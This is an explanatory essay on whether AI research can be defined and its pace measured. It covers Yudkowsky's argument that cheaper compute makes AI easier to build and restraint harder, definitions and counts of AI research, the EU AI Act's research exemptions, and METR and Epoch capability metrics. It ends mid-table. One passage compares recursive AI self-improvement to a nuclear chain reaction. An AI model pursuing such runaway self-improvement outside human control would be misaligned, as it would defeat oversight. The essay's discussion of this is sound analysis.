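# Can the pace of AI research be measured, and do better hardware and brain science make AI easier to build?

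## The argument that AI keeps getting easier to build

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the attempt to make computers do what people do by thinking, such as translating a letter, recognising a face, proving a theorem or writing a program. The field draws on advances in computer hardware and neuroscience that happen largely for other reasons. Engineers make computers faster and cheaper mostly for other customers, and neuroscientists learn more each year about how brains work, mostly for medicine and out of curiosity. An argument that goes back at least to 2001 concludes that nobody can hold AI back for long, both because of these two trends and because it is doubtful that anyone can say what AI research is or how fast it moves.

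In its full form the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI research has no clear edge. Nobody can draw a line with all the work that leads to AI on one side of it.
2. Nobody can read off the pace of the field.
3. More computing power lowers the insight that a builder needs for a given AI.
4. Better knowledge of minds lowers it again.
5. So any restraint on AI must tighten every year or fail.

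Each of the four premises can be true while the others are false. Pure mathematics has a fairly clear boundary, yet there is no measure of its pace, so doubts about pace don't depend on doubts about the boundary. Computing power could substitute for insight even if neuroscience never taught AI builders anything. The conclusion requires at least one of the two claims that building AI takes less and less insight, and it requires the trend behind that claim to continue. The unclear boundary and unmeasured pace make AI harder to regulate but no easier to build. A legislature that cannot define AI research will write a ban with loopholes, and one that cannot tell how near a dangerous system is will not know how much to tighten the rules.

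The claims in the list are also in some tension. Someone who holds that nobody can measure the pace of AI can still say that AI is getting easier to build, but not how much easier it gets each year. The phrase "must tighten every year" therefore sounds much more alarming than the claim they can support, which is "must tighten at some unknown speed, perhaps a slow one".

### Yudkowsky in 2001 and 2008

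The claim about computing and the conclusion about restraint appear together in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is mainly about how to build what he called "Friendly AI", an AI that benefits people and does not harm them. Near the end, he began a discussion of policy by saying that nobody knew how much computing power it takes to build an AI, and that the amount probably depended on how clever the researchers were. He added that how clever the researchers have to be depends, in turn, on how much computing power they have.

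Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a falling line, which in 2001 was still far above any human level. In his picture, AI arrives when the line falls to the level of the best AI project. Most people at the time instead pictured computing power as a rising curve that would one day pass the power of a human brain.

AI gets easier to build as computing power grows because search can replace understanding. A programmer with little computing power has to know why a design works, but one with a great deal can generate many variant programs, keep those that perform best, vary them again and repeat until something works. Yudkowsky expected this "directed evolution" to match or beat deliberate design once computing became plentiful enough, and thought any good hacker might then be able to build an AI. He thought AI might later come about by accident, given one machine a thousand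 times as powerful as a brain or a global network a million times as powerful. He did not derive either figure, and both are best read as guesses.

He did not think that computing power would make an AI any safer. He saw working out how to make an AI Friendly as a problem of design and understanding, so it would stay just as hard while building an AI got easier. He therefore worried about cheap computing and wanted Friendly AI to arrive soon after AI first became feasible.

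Yudkowsky's section on "relinquishment" (6.2.2 in the current edition, 4.2.2 in the older numbering) applies the same reasoning to a ban. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in 2000 that certain technologies must be given up. Yudkowsky distinguished technologies such as cloning, which a ban need only keep rare, from AI and nanotechnology, which a ban must stop anyone from ever developing. He saw no way to do that. The most he could imagine was a policy against AI in the United States and most other countries. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, putting AI within reach of countries outside the agreement, then of factions, then of a lone hacker in a basement.

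He suggested that anyone who wanted to stop the chips as well should first try, as a trial run, to get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. This is a harsh test, because persuading states to surrender weapons they already own is a different task from keeping newcomers from making them, and failing at the first is little evidence about the second.

He added that a failed ban would itself do harm. It would drive projects out of public view, leave people who care less about safety in the lead, and slow AI progress relative to computing power, so that whoever finally built AI would have more powerful machines. He proposed instead picking the technology one prefers and speeding it up, since that helps even without a political majority.

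In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, who had himself written on superintelligent machines, called it a fundamental error for this reasoning to leave out the political process. He quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be unworkable. The objection is valid because the claim that computing makes AI easier to build is about technology, and the forecast that governments will not keep up needs separate evidence about politics.

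Seven years later, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He wrote that any technology that increases available computing power lowers the minimum theoretical sophistication needed to build AI but doesn't help make it Friendly, so he counted such technology as a net negative. He then joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. The name refers to Moore's Law, the observation that chips improve at a steady exponential rate.

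The 2008 chapter is more careful about restraint than the 2001 text. Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Speeding up a good technology takes one determined group. Slowing a bad one takes a majority, which he considered difficult but sometimes possible given decades. Halting one tends to take everybody, which he considered impossible. He advised readers to ask how much they can speed technologies up or slow them down, and which they would like to see first.

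He also named a condition that the five-step version leaves out. A majority strategy works only if a single defector cannot cause a global catastrophe. If one can, repeated attempts at AI are like dealing from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. In his view, whether one can depends on what kinds of AI are possible, which no vote can change. The words "or fail" in the conclusion depend on the assumption that a single defector can cause a catastrophe. If a defector can do only limited damage, a restraint that some people evade may still be worth having, as most laws are.

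In the chapter, Yudkowsky was more hopeful about knowledge of minds. He compared intelligence to life in the time of Lord Kelvin, who thought life's influence on matter was beyond scientific inquiry. Yudkowsky held that people can build Friendly AI only once intelligence stops being a mystery. Cheaper chips do little to help any builder, careless or careful, make AI safe. A better science of minds could help both kinds of builder create AI, but it could also help careful ones build it well, so advances in hardware and in the science of minds need not carry the same risk.

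### Compute, efficiency and a simple model

Yudkowsky wrote before today's dominant methods, and "insight" is hard to quantify. A few terms from current practice make the claim more precise.

A present-day AI model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for turning an input into an output. To set the parameters, a computer trains the model by running an example through it, measuring how wrong the output is, shifting every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this over a very large number of examples. Running the model means computing an output for a new input without changing the parameters. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, or to do AI research. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training, whereas chip speed is measured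 in FLOP per second.

For language models a common rule of thumb puts training at about six FLOP for each parameter and each token of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and running at about two. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and a training text of 10 trillion tokens. Training it costs

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need about 190 years to train this model. Ten thousand such chips would need a week if they were never idle, and longer in practice because real chips sometimes are. Once the model is trained, a single chip could in principle generate about 5,000 tokens per second with it. Training a model takes far more computation than each use of it, which is why proposals to limit AI often target training.

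Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. A method that reaches the same test score as another with a quarter of the compute is four times as efficient.

Now choose a base year and call the efficiency of that year's best methods 1. Let *A* be the efficiency of the methods a project uses, relative to that year, and *C* the compute it can afford. Let *K* be the compute that the base-year methods would have needed for some capability. The project reaches the capability when

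$$A \times C \geq K.$$

The project's effective compute is *A* × *C*, so it needs an efficiency of *K*/*C*, which falls as *C* grows. This is Yudkowsky's falling line with units added. If *K* is 10²⁶ FLOP, a project with 10²⁴ FLOP needs methods 100 times as efficient as those of the base year, one with 10²⁵ needs methods ten times as efficient, and one with 10²⁶ can use the base-year methods.

The joke that the IQ required drops by one point every eighteen months is consistent with this argument if computing power doubles in that time. Each doubling halves the efficiency required and lowers the IQ required by a fixed amount. But that rate adds up to only ten points in fifteen years, and nobody has measured how much computing power makes up for a point of IQ.

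Restraining one factor delays a project but does not stop it if the other keeps growing. If a project falls short of *K* by a factor of about a thousand, or ten doublings, and *A* and *C* each double every two years, then effective compute doubles every year and the project reaches *K* in ten years. If a law freezes *C* but *A* keeps growing at the same rate, the project takes twenty years. These figures are invented, but researchers have since measured how fast methods improve.

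To keep the capability out of reach for good, a limit on compute would have to stay below *K*/*A*, and so halve every two years as methods improve. A ban on research that leaves chips alone would have to hold *A* below *K*/*C*, and so cover less and less sophisticated work as computers get cheaper. The claim that a restraint "must tighten every year" is therefore true of any restraint that controls one factor while the other keeps growing, but not of one that could freeze both. Yudkowsky thought freezing both was out of the question, but his reasons were political and don't follow from the formula.

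The model is crude. It has no term for data, though a project with ample compute may stall if it has too little data to train on. It treats every advance as a saving of compute, but some ideas make possible what older methods could not have done with any amount of compute. For such a capability, *K* is infinite until someone has the idea. The model also omits the skilled people who have to find good methods and get them to work, often using know-how that isn't in any paper.

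Ten times the effective compute does not necessarily produce ten times the intelligence. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky imagined a promising prototype that attracts $100 million and a thousand times the hardware, and doubted that its effective intelligence would increase anything like a thousandfold. He admitted that he had no calculation to support this. His only comparison was with biology, where humans have brains about three times as large as chimpanzees' and six times the prefrontal cortex. He inferred that software matters more than hardware, but that a little more hardware can support much better software.

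### Two senses of "easier"

"AI gets easier to build" can mean that reaching a given level of capability takes fewer resources than it used to, or that the next advance takes less effort than the last one. People confuse the two, but only the first follows from the model above.

Suppose that three successive capabilities require 10²⁴, 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ FLOP with base-year methods, and that effective compute grows tenfold every three years. A developer that has just reached the first capability waits six years for the second and nine more for the third. Meanwhile, the compute needed for the first keeps falling, until small companies and then hobbyists can afford it. Existing capabilities therefore keep getting cheaper even as new ones take longer to reach. Methods can also get harder to improve while *A* keeps rising, for example if each doubling of *A* takes twice as many researchers as the one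 before.

Whether the next step gets easier matters most once AI systems help to build their successors. In 2008, Yudkowsky compared this kind of self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction depended on the average number of further fissions that each fission set off. If that number is just below one, the reaction dies away. At 1.0006, the value Fermi's pile reached, neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement in an AI might have a similar threshold. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 others, a single one starts a chain that stops after roughly 1,700 improvements, whereas at 1.0006 the chain can grow without limit.

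The comparison shows that steady effort can produce an abrupt result, but it offers no evidence about which side of the threshold AI research is on. Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that the parties to this dispute write down explicit curves for the return on investment, so that each could say which assumptions the historical record rules out. He listed the evolution of human ancestors, Moore's law and the improvement of chess programs among the evidence people had brought to the question.

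The two senses of "easier to build" have different implications for efforts to restrain AI. A treaty meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of everyone's hands becomes harder to maintain as fixed capabilities get cheaper to build, even if the most advanced systems have stopped improving. But if a policy is meant only to slow the leading developers, and each new advance is harder than the last, the difficulty of the work already slows them somewhat.

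## What counts as AI research

The argument's first premise is that AI research has no clear boundary. Conference organisers still decide which papers are off topic, statisticians count the field's output, and legislators write definitions into bills. They draw the boundary in different places because some define the field by its aim and others by its methods, the community that does the work, or the product that the work improves.

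### Four ways to draw the line

The oldest definitions of AI research go by its aim. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, defined AI as the science of getting machines to do tasks that would take intelligence if people did them. Definitions of the aim vary, however. As Martínez-Plumed, Loe and colleagues explain in *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), some concern how a machine thinks and others only what it does, and some take people as the standard while others take an ideal of rational behaviour. Minsky's definition covers payroll software, since working out wages takes a clerk some intelligence, but few people would call writing it AI research. It also leaves out Claude Shannon's experiments of around 1950, in which people guessed the next letter of an English text, because Shannon's aim was to measure how predictable English is. Developers now train language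 models mainly by having them predict the next piece of a text.

A definition by method lists techniques, such as neural networks (layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections), search through plans, and reasoning from rules. Anyone can check a paper against such a list, which makes the definition useful for counting papers. But it would also include a paper by a hospital team that runs an off-the-shelf neural network on chest X-rays, even though that work is medical research that uses AI as a new tool.

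Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem*, gathered 594 AI terms from online glossaries and found about 1.09 million papers from 1970 to 2017 with at least one of the terms in the title or abstract. About 48% of the papers belonged to fields other than computer science, mathematics and statistics. Researchers who develop AI rarely wrote papers with those who only apply it, so separating the two groups would at least split few joint projects. A list of methods also leaves out work that contains no method, such as ImageNet, the dataset of labelled photographs on which researchers trained the image classifiers of the 2010s.

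One can instead count whatever appears at AI conferences and in AI journals, or whatever people with AI job titles do. This definition by community keeps up with the field and needs no theory of intelligence, but it includes work that studies AI without building any. For example, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, tracks attendance at sixteen AI conferences, including FAccT, where many papers deal with the fairness of automated decisions. The definition also misses company engineers who publish nothing and whose job title is software engineer.

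The fourth definition covers any work that improves a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time. This definition best matches the worry behind most proposals for restraint. But it counts an engineer who redesigns a data centre's cooling so that the chips can run faster as an AI researcher. It also leaves out much of what AI researchers do. For example, Stanford HAI describes MSAPairformer, a model of protein sequences with only 111 million parameters, which beat the previous leading methods on a test called ProteinGym. Building it was plainly AI research, but it didn't improve any frontier model. The definition is also hard to apply, because nobody knows whether an idea will improve a frontier model until somebody has tried it on one.

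### How the count changes with the definition

In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) measured how much the choice of definition matters. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They trained SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to predict which of some 35 million articles belong to AI. The training examples came from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. Authors there tag each paper with a subject, and moderators check the tags. In effect, the researchers extended the arXiv community's definition of AI to journal articles that nobody had tagged.

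They then ran a deliberately simple comparison of countries. For each year from 2010 to 2019 they took the most-cited one percent of AI articles and worked out the shares of China, the United States and the European Union. The year in which China moved ahead depends on which part of AI one looks at:

| Articles compared | China passes the EU | China passes the US |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 2015 | 2018 |
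| Computer vision | 2014 | 2017 |
| Robotics | 2017 | 2019 |
| Natural language processing | 2019 | No crossing |

The top row shows China in the lead since 2018, but it doesn't show the American lead in natural language processing. This branch of AI works on human language and produced today's frontier models.

Murdick and colleagues also compared three ways of finding AI articles. A search for more than a hundred keywords and patterns found 1.08 million published since 2010. A method from the publisher Elsevier, which uses machine learning to weight its keywords, found 1.42 million, and the SciBERT model found 1.73 million. Only 504,000 articles appeared in all three sets, or 18.8% of those that appeared in at least one. This overlap rose to 32% among the most-cited one percent of articles.

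The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, had projected that China would pass the United States in top-cited papers in 2025, seven years after the CSET date. Differing definitions of AI explain only part of that gap. The two sets of AI articles overlapped by 29%, but the teams also used different databases and different methods for assigning authors to countries and handling ties in citation counts. The CSET results therefore show the direction of change fairly reliably, since China overtook the EU in every branch, but the date much less reliably.

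Murdick and colleagues report that SciBERT did 88% better than the other methods on articles from 2010 to 2014 and 47% better on those from 2015 to 2019. They ran this test on arXiv articles, using the same kind of tags the model had learned from. The result is good evidence that the model reproduces arXiv's tagging, but not that arXiv's authors put the boundary of AI research in the right place. Murdick and colleagues acknowledge that people may dispute which experts to learn from.

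### One search strategy, step by step

Most counts of AI research rely on lists of words that someone has to choose. Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021) explained their choices in unusual detail in *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*.

1. On 21 February 2020 they searched the Web of Science, a large index of journal articles, for "artificial intelligence" and got 24,807 records. Many only applied AI in some industry. They kept the 9,422 records in eight computing categories, then read titles and abstracts and deleted another 818, which left 8,604. To these they added 32,640 records from 19 specialised AI journals.
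2. From the keywords attached to these records they drew 214 candidate terms, 111 from the topic search and 103 more from the journals.
3. They made ten general terms, such as "machine learning" and "expert system", into a core query. For each of the other 204 terms they calculated a hit ratio:

$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{records that both the term and the core query find}}{\text{records that the term finds}}$$

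They accepted the 28 terms that scored 70% or more and rejected those that scored 30% or less. For each of the 84 terms in between, they read the abstracts of 25 randomly chosen records that the core query had missed, and accepted the term if more than half concerned AI. Sixty-one of these terms passed. They also added everything that the Web of Science files under "artificial intelligence".

The procedure is open and repeatable, but some of its decisions rest on little evidence. "Adaptive learning" failed because 12 of its 25 abstracts concerned AI, one short of a majority. A sample this small has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so the term could easily have passed with a different sample. "Gradient descent" failed with 7 out of 25 because people in many other fields also use it, although it is the basic procedure for training neural networks.

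The 30% cut-off matters more. "Computer vision" scored 28.7%, so Liu and colleagues dropped it without reading any abstracts, although the core query had missed about 8,100 of the term's 11,386 records. Their fourth step recovers some of those papers, but not the ones in journals that the index files under other categories. Terms get a higher hit ratio when they appear alongside words the field already uses. A new branch with its own vocabulary would therefore score low and stay out of the count until its authors adopted the older words, even though someone measuring the pace of AI would most want to see new branches.

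### Papers, people, money and machines

Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 English-language AI publications in computer science for 2024, up from roughly 102,000 in 2013. They make up 40.9% of all computer science publications in OpenAlex, the catalogue Stanford HAI uses. A program identifies them by matching titles and abstracts to a list of 15,000 topics.

Using a Microsoft catalogue, Jonah Sinick and a co-author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that about 10% of computer science publications from 2005 to 2010 were listed under "artificial intelligence". Adding machine learning, computer vision and language processing, which had their own headings, raised the share to about 20%. In Stanford HAI's data for 2024, about 196,000 papers are labelled "machine learning". The rise from 10% to 41% therefore reflects both growth in the field and the classification of machine learning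 as AI.

Counts by country are incomplete because the catalogue lists no country for 39.3% of the 2024 publications. China accounts for 17.8%, Europe for 11.1% and the United States for 7.3%, but this ranking could change if the publications with no country listed came mostly from one place.

To count people, Stanford HAI uses data from Zeki, a company that tracks authors and inventors with visible AI output, such as papers, datasets and models. The United States had 220,520 of them in 2025, India 50,460 and Germany 48,520. The data do not cover China. The count is also broad. Healthcare and bioinformatics is one of the most common specialisms, so many of these people probably apply AI to biology and medicine rather than develop it. Conference attendance is a stricter measure and gives a much smaller number. NeurIPS, the largest of the AI conferences in the survey, drew about 26,000 people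 in 2025. Software counts also depend on how strict the criteria are. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, held about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, but only 206,880 of them had "stars", a mark of approval, from at least ten users.

The biggest disagreement is between counts of papers, most of which come from universities, and counts of notable models, almost all of which come from companies. Universities produced 68.1% of the 2024 publications with a known author affiliation, and companies produced 11.5%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, keeps a hand-picked list of notable models, chosen for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation. Companies made 93 of the 102 models on its 2025 list, and universities made two. The number of company papers among the year's 100 most-cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. The drop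 is consistent with companies having begun to keep their best work to themselves, though citations to recent papers are still coming in and the ranking may change.

Research spending is harder to count, because the published totals describe investment. Private investment in American AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure omits state funds. Much of that money pays for data centres, sales staff and services to customers. Isolating the research takes guesswork even when budgets are public. Sinick and his co-author estimated what the US National Science Foundation spent on AI in 2011. Of the $636 million it received for computer science, $169 million went to a division with three programmes, one of them close to AI. They assumed that this programme got a third of the division's money, or about $56 million, which was 9% of the computer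 science funding.

Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That total includes chips used to answer customers' questions, so the capacity used for research is smaller, probably much smaller.

Companies could supply much of the information missing from these figures, but they now publish less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest models. Of the 102 notable models of 2025, developers released 81 without training code and only four with open-source training code. Epoch AI still estimates training compute, either from the chips and how heavily the developer used them or by calculating how many operations the model's design and data require. When it can do neither, it infers compute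 from the model's test scores. Estimates based on test scores can't be used to study how performance depends on compute, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

Outsiders see even less of the work done before a model's final training. Researchers seldom publish failed experiments, and companies may keep a successful method secret for years. Companies also keep private how they divide their chips between experiments, training and customers. The number of papers companies publish could therefore fall whether their research is speeding up or slowing down.

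### Why the edge moves

Once a problem is solved, people tend to stop calling the solution AI. In 1968 researchers published A*, a search method they had devised to help a robot find its way around. Programs now use A* and related methods to plan car journeys, and few drivers would say they were using AI. Some municipal officials have not counted automated licence plate readers as AI either, although the readers depend on machine recognition of printed characters, which was once a hard research problem.

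Published papers show similar shifts. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues sorted the papers at two leading AI conferences between 1997 and 2017 by topic. The shares on heuristic search, the family that includes A*, and on knowledge representation fell, and only machine learning's share rose clearly throughout. Gargiulo and colleagues found that terms from logic programming, common in the early decades, had dropped away by about 1995. Someone who measured AI research by searching for those terms would wrongly conclude that it had declined.

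This habit makes the field look less successful than it has been, because its finished work stops being counted as AI. Marketing has the opposite effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a think tank, notes that companies sell some products as AI that their own engineers would call classic statistical methods. The two errors don't cancel out, because renaming leads to an undercount of old successes, while marketing inflates the count of new products.

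The boundary of AI research also shifts because decisive contributions come from outside the field. Engineers designed graphics chips to draw video games, which requires many simple calculations at once, as does training a neural network. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto trained an image classifier called AlexNet on two of these chips, and its success turned much of the field towards neural networks. In 2005, nobody counting AI research by aim, method or community would have included the design of graphics chips.

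AI research has never belonged to a single discipline. Gargiulo and colleagues measured how widely AI papers were spread across the sciences. Before 1988 the spread was broad, with contributions from engineering, philosophy and psychology. The papers then became more concentrated in computer science, mathematics and statistics until 2010, and have spread out again since. A definition of AI research that fitted the field in 2010 would therefore be too narrow for 1980 or for today.

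### Five pieces of work under four definitions

Applying the four definitions to the same cases shows where they differ. Suppose one team designs a faster chip and another finds a training routine that reaches the same result with less compute. A third maps the neurons in part of a brain and the connections between them. A mathematician proves how quickly an optimisation procedure that improves a solution in small steps gets close to the best answer. A fifth group builds a tool for finding out what the parameters inside a trained model do.

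| Work | By aim | By method | By community | By product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chip | Only if designed for AI | No | No | Yes, if developers train on it |
| More efficient training routine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once a frontier developer adopts it |
| Brain map | No | Yes, if the team traces neurons with a neural network | No | Not directly |
| Proof about optimisation | No | Depends on the list | Depends on where it appears | Only if somebody builds on it |
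| Tool for inspecting models | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Only if the findings improve a model |

Each of the five cases counts as AI research under at least one of the four definitions, but only the training routine can count under all four. The proof is the strangest case, because under the community definition it is AI research if the mathematician sends it to NeurIPS but not if she sends the same pages to a mathematics journal.

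The brain map counts as AI research if research is classified by method, because teams that map brains use neural networks to follow each neuron through stacks of microscope images. A keyword search would pick up their papers whether or not AI builders ever learn anything from the map.

The inspection tool matters most for policy. If a government banned AI research and defined it by method or by community, it would ban such tools too, even though inspectors would want more of them to check whether models are dangerous. If it banned only work that improves frontier models, the tool would be legal until its findings helped somebody build a better model.

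### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

Legislators who regulate AI have to define it. In a study for Aspen Digital, Garcia and Tursman observe that lawmakers reuse one another's definitions, and that a badly scoped one then has unintended effects when officials enforce it. The Carnegie Endowment describes a choice between defining AI by comparison with people and defining it by technical traits, which is close to the choice between aim and method. It also thinks drafters can often find a definition that suits the particular application.

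The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains two exclusions for research. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers any research, testing or development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

The exclusion for work before release avoids most of the problems in the table. An official only has to decide whether somebody has released a product or started to use it, not whether a proof or a training routine counts as AI research. Release usually leaves evidence, such as a contract or a public website. The drafters could exclude earlier work because the Act mainly regulates products. A law meant to prevent dangerous research could not use the same exclusion, because the research is over by the time of release.

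The exclusion for scientific purposes is harder to apply, since the Act does not define scientific research. A university model used only for laboratory experiments is clearly exempt, but it loses the exemption if a company builds it into a product. Use inside a company is less clear. The Act treats a firm's own use of a system in the EU as putting it into service, so a firm that lets its accountants use an unreleased system has gone beyond development. If the firm's engineers use the system only to run AI experiments, and nobody else uses it, the firm can argue that it is still only doing research. As AI systems do more of the work of AI research, firms could make this argument about more of their use.

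### Whether a clear core is enough

Someone who thinks restraint is workable can reply that this vagueness is harmless, since every field has unclear boundaries. On this view, only the training of frontier models matters, and anyone can recognise it because it keeps a building full of chips running on one job for months.

The reply is right for some purposes, such as applying the AI Act's compute threshold, which doesn't require a definition of AI research. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model in the earlier example took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, but training it on twice as much text would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed it. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, so the duty can arise while the model is still in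 development.

The core also has unclear boundaries, though. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that even "AI model" and "AI system" lack clear, consistent definitions, although laws give different duties to the people responsible for each. People can also disagree about how to count a model's training compute. A developer may run hundreds of small trials before the final training run, or have a large model write the text on which a smaller one trains. Including that compute can push the new model's total above the 10²⁵ threshold. A legislature can settle these questions by writing accounting rules, as it does for taxes, and can require companies to hand over figures that they now keep secret.

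Size is also an imperfect guide to capability. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, gets comparable results on several tests because its builders chose and cleaned the training data carefully. "Comparable" overstates how close some of the results are. On the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition for American schools, OLMo 3 scores 78.1% and Grok 4 scores 92.7%, according to the survey. Even so, a regulator who watched only the largest training runs would have missed a model not far behind the leaders.

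The bigger gap in the reply is that it mainly covers one of the two sources of improvement. In the simple model above, a project's reach depends on its compute *C* and on the efficiency of its methods *A*. A regulator who monitors large training runs can see most of *C* but little of *A*, which grows through small experiments, published papers and ideas from other fields, much of it far from any frontier model. A rule about large training runs therefore does not need a definition of AI research. But a government that also wanted to hold down *A* would have to decide which training routines and which proofs people may work on. To do that, it would have to separate AI research from other work, which nobody has managed to do.

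## Measuring progress by what AI systems can do

Researchers can measure how fast AI is moving by testing what AI systems can do, such as whether a model can fix a given bug, without deciding which work counts as AI research. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress, because models go from scoring near zero to near the top within a few years. To measure progress over many years, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, orders tasks by how long they take people, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score.

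### The time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR calculated this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer could score. The shortest take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One that takes eight hours is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.
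2. They had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. For 21 tasks they relied on researchers' estimates.
3. They ran each model about eight times on each task, inside a program that let it type commands, see the results and try again.
4. For each model they fitted a curve for the chance *P* that it completes a task that takes people time *t*:

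$$P = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

5. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of *h* against each model's release date.

The number *h* is the 50% horizon, since *t* = *h* makes the bracket zero and σ(0) is one half. β determines how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting *P* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *h* × 4^(−1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a ratio of five gives a β of about 0.86. A model with a two-hour horizon and this β would complete 86% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be about 35 seconds if the curve held for tasks that short, but METR has too few very short tasks to check.

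On this measure, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. The trend line through all the models shows the horizon doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that it updates with new results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

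The human times are also less reliable than they seem. The people METR hires don't know the project they are working on. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. There is probably an error in the other direction too, because METR leaves failed attempts out of the average, and only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. If people mostly failed because they ran out of time or patience, the hardest tasks take longer than the recorded times.

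### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index needs no human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and assumed that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big).$$

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The method resembles item response theory, which designers of school and psychological tests use to separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

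Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 3, one with difficulty 1 and the other with difficulty 2.5. In Ho and colleagues' results, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula then gives GPT-4 86% on the easy benchmark and 6% on the hard one, and it gives GPT-5 99% and 61%. The hard benchmark separates these two models much better than the easy one does, but the easy one would separate two weak models much better.

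Nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer starts with all of them at zero and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Despite the missing scores, the method can compare models that have no benchmark in common. If some other models were tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is.

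The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The public index applies the same method to 41 benchmarks and uses larger numbers. Google DeepMind, which makes some of the ranked models, paid for the paper, and two of its researchers co-wrote it, though Epoch AI says it has full rights over the index.

A single number doesn't show which kinds of task a model does well. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software, and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A company that moved its effort from images to code could therefore gain or lose points depending on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch had collected.

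### Different speeds for the same years

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The doubling time depended heavily on where the trend line started:

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Month-long horizon if the trend holds |
|---|---|---|---|
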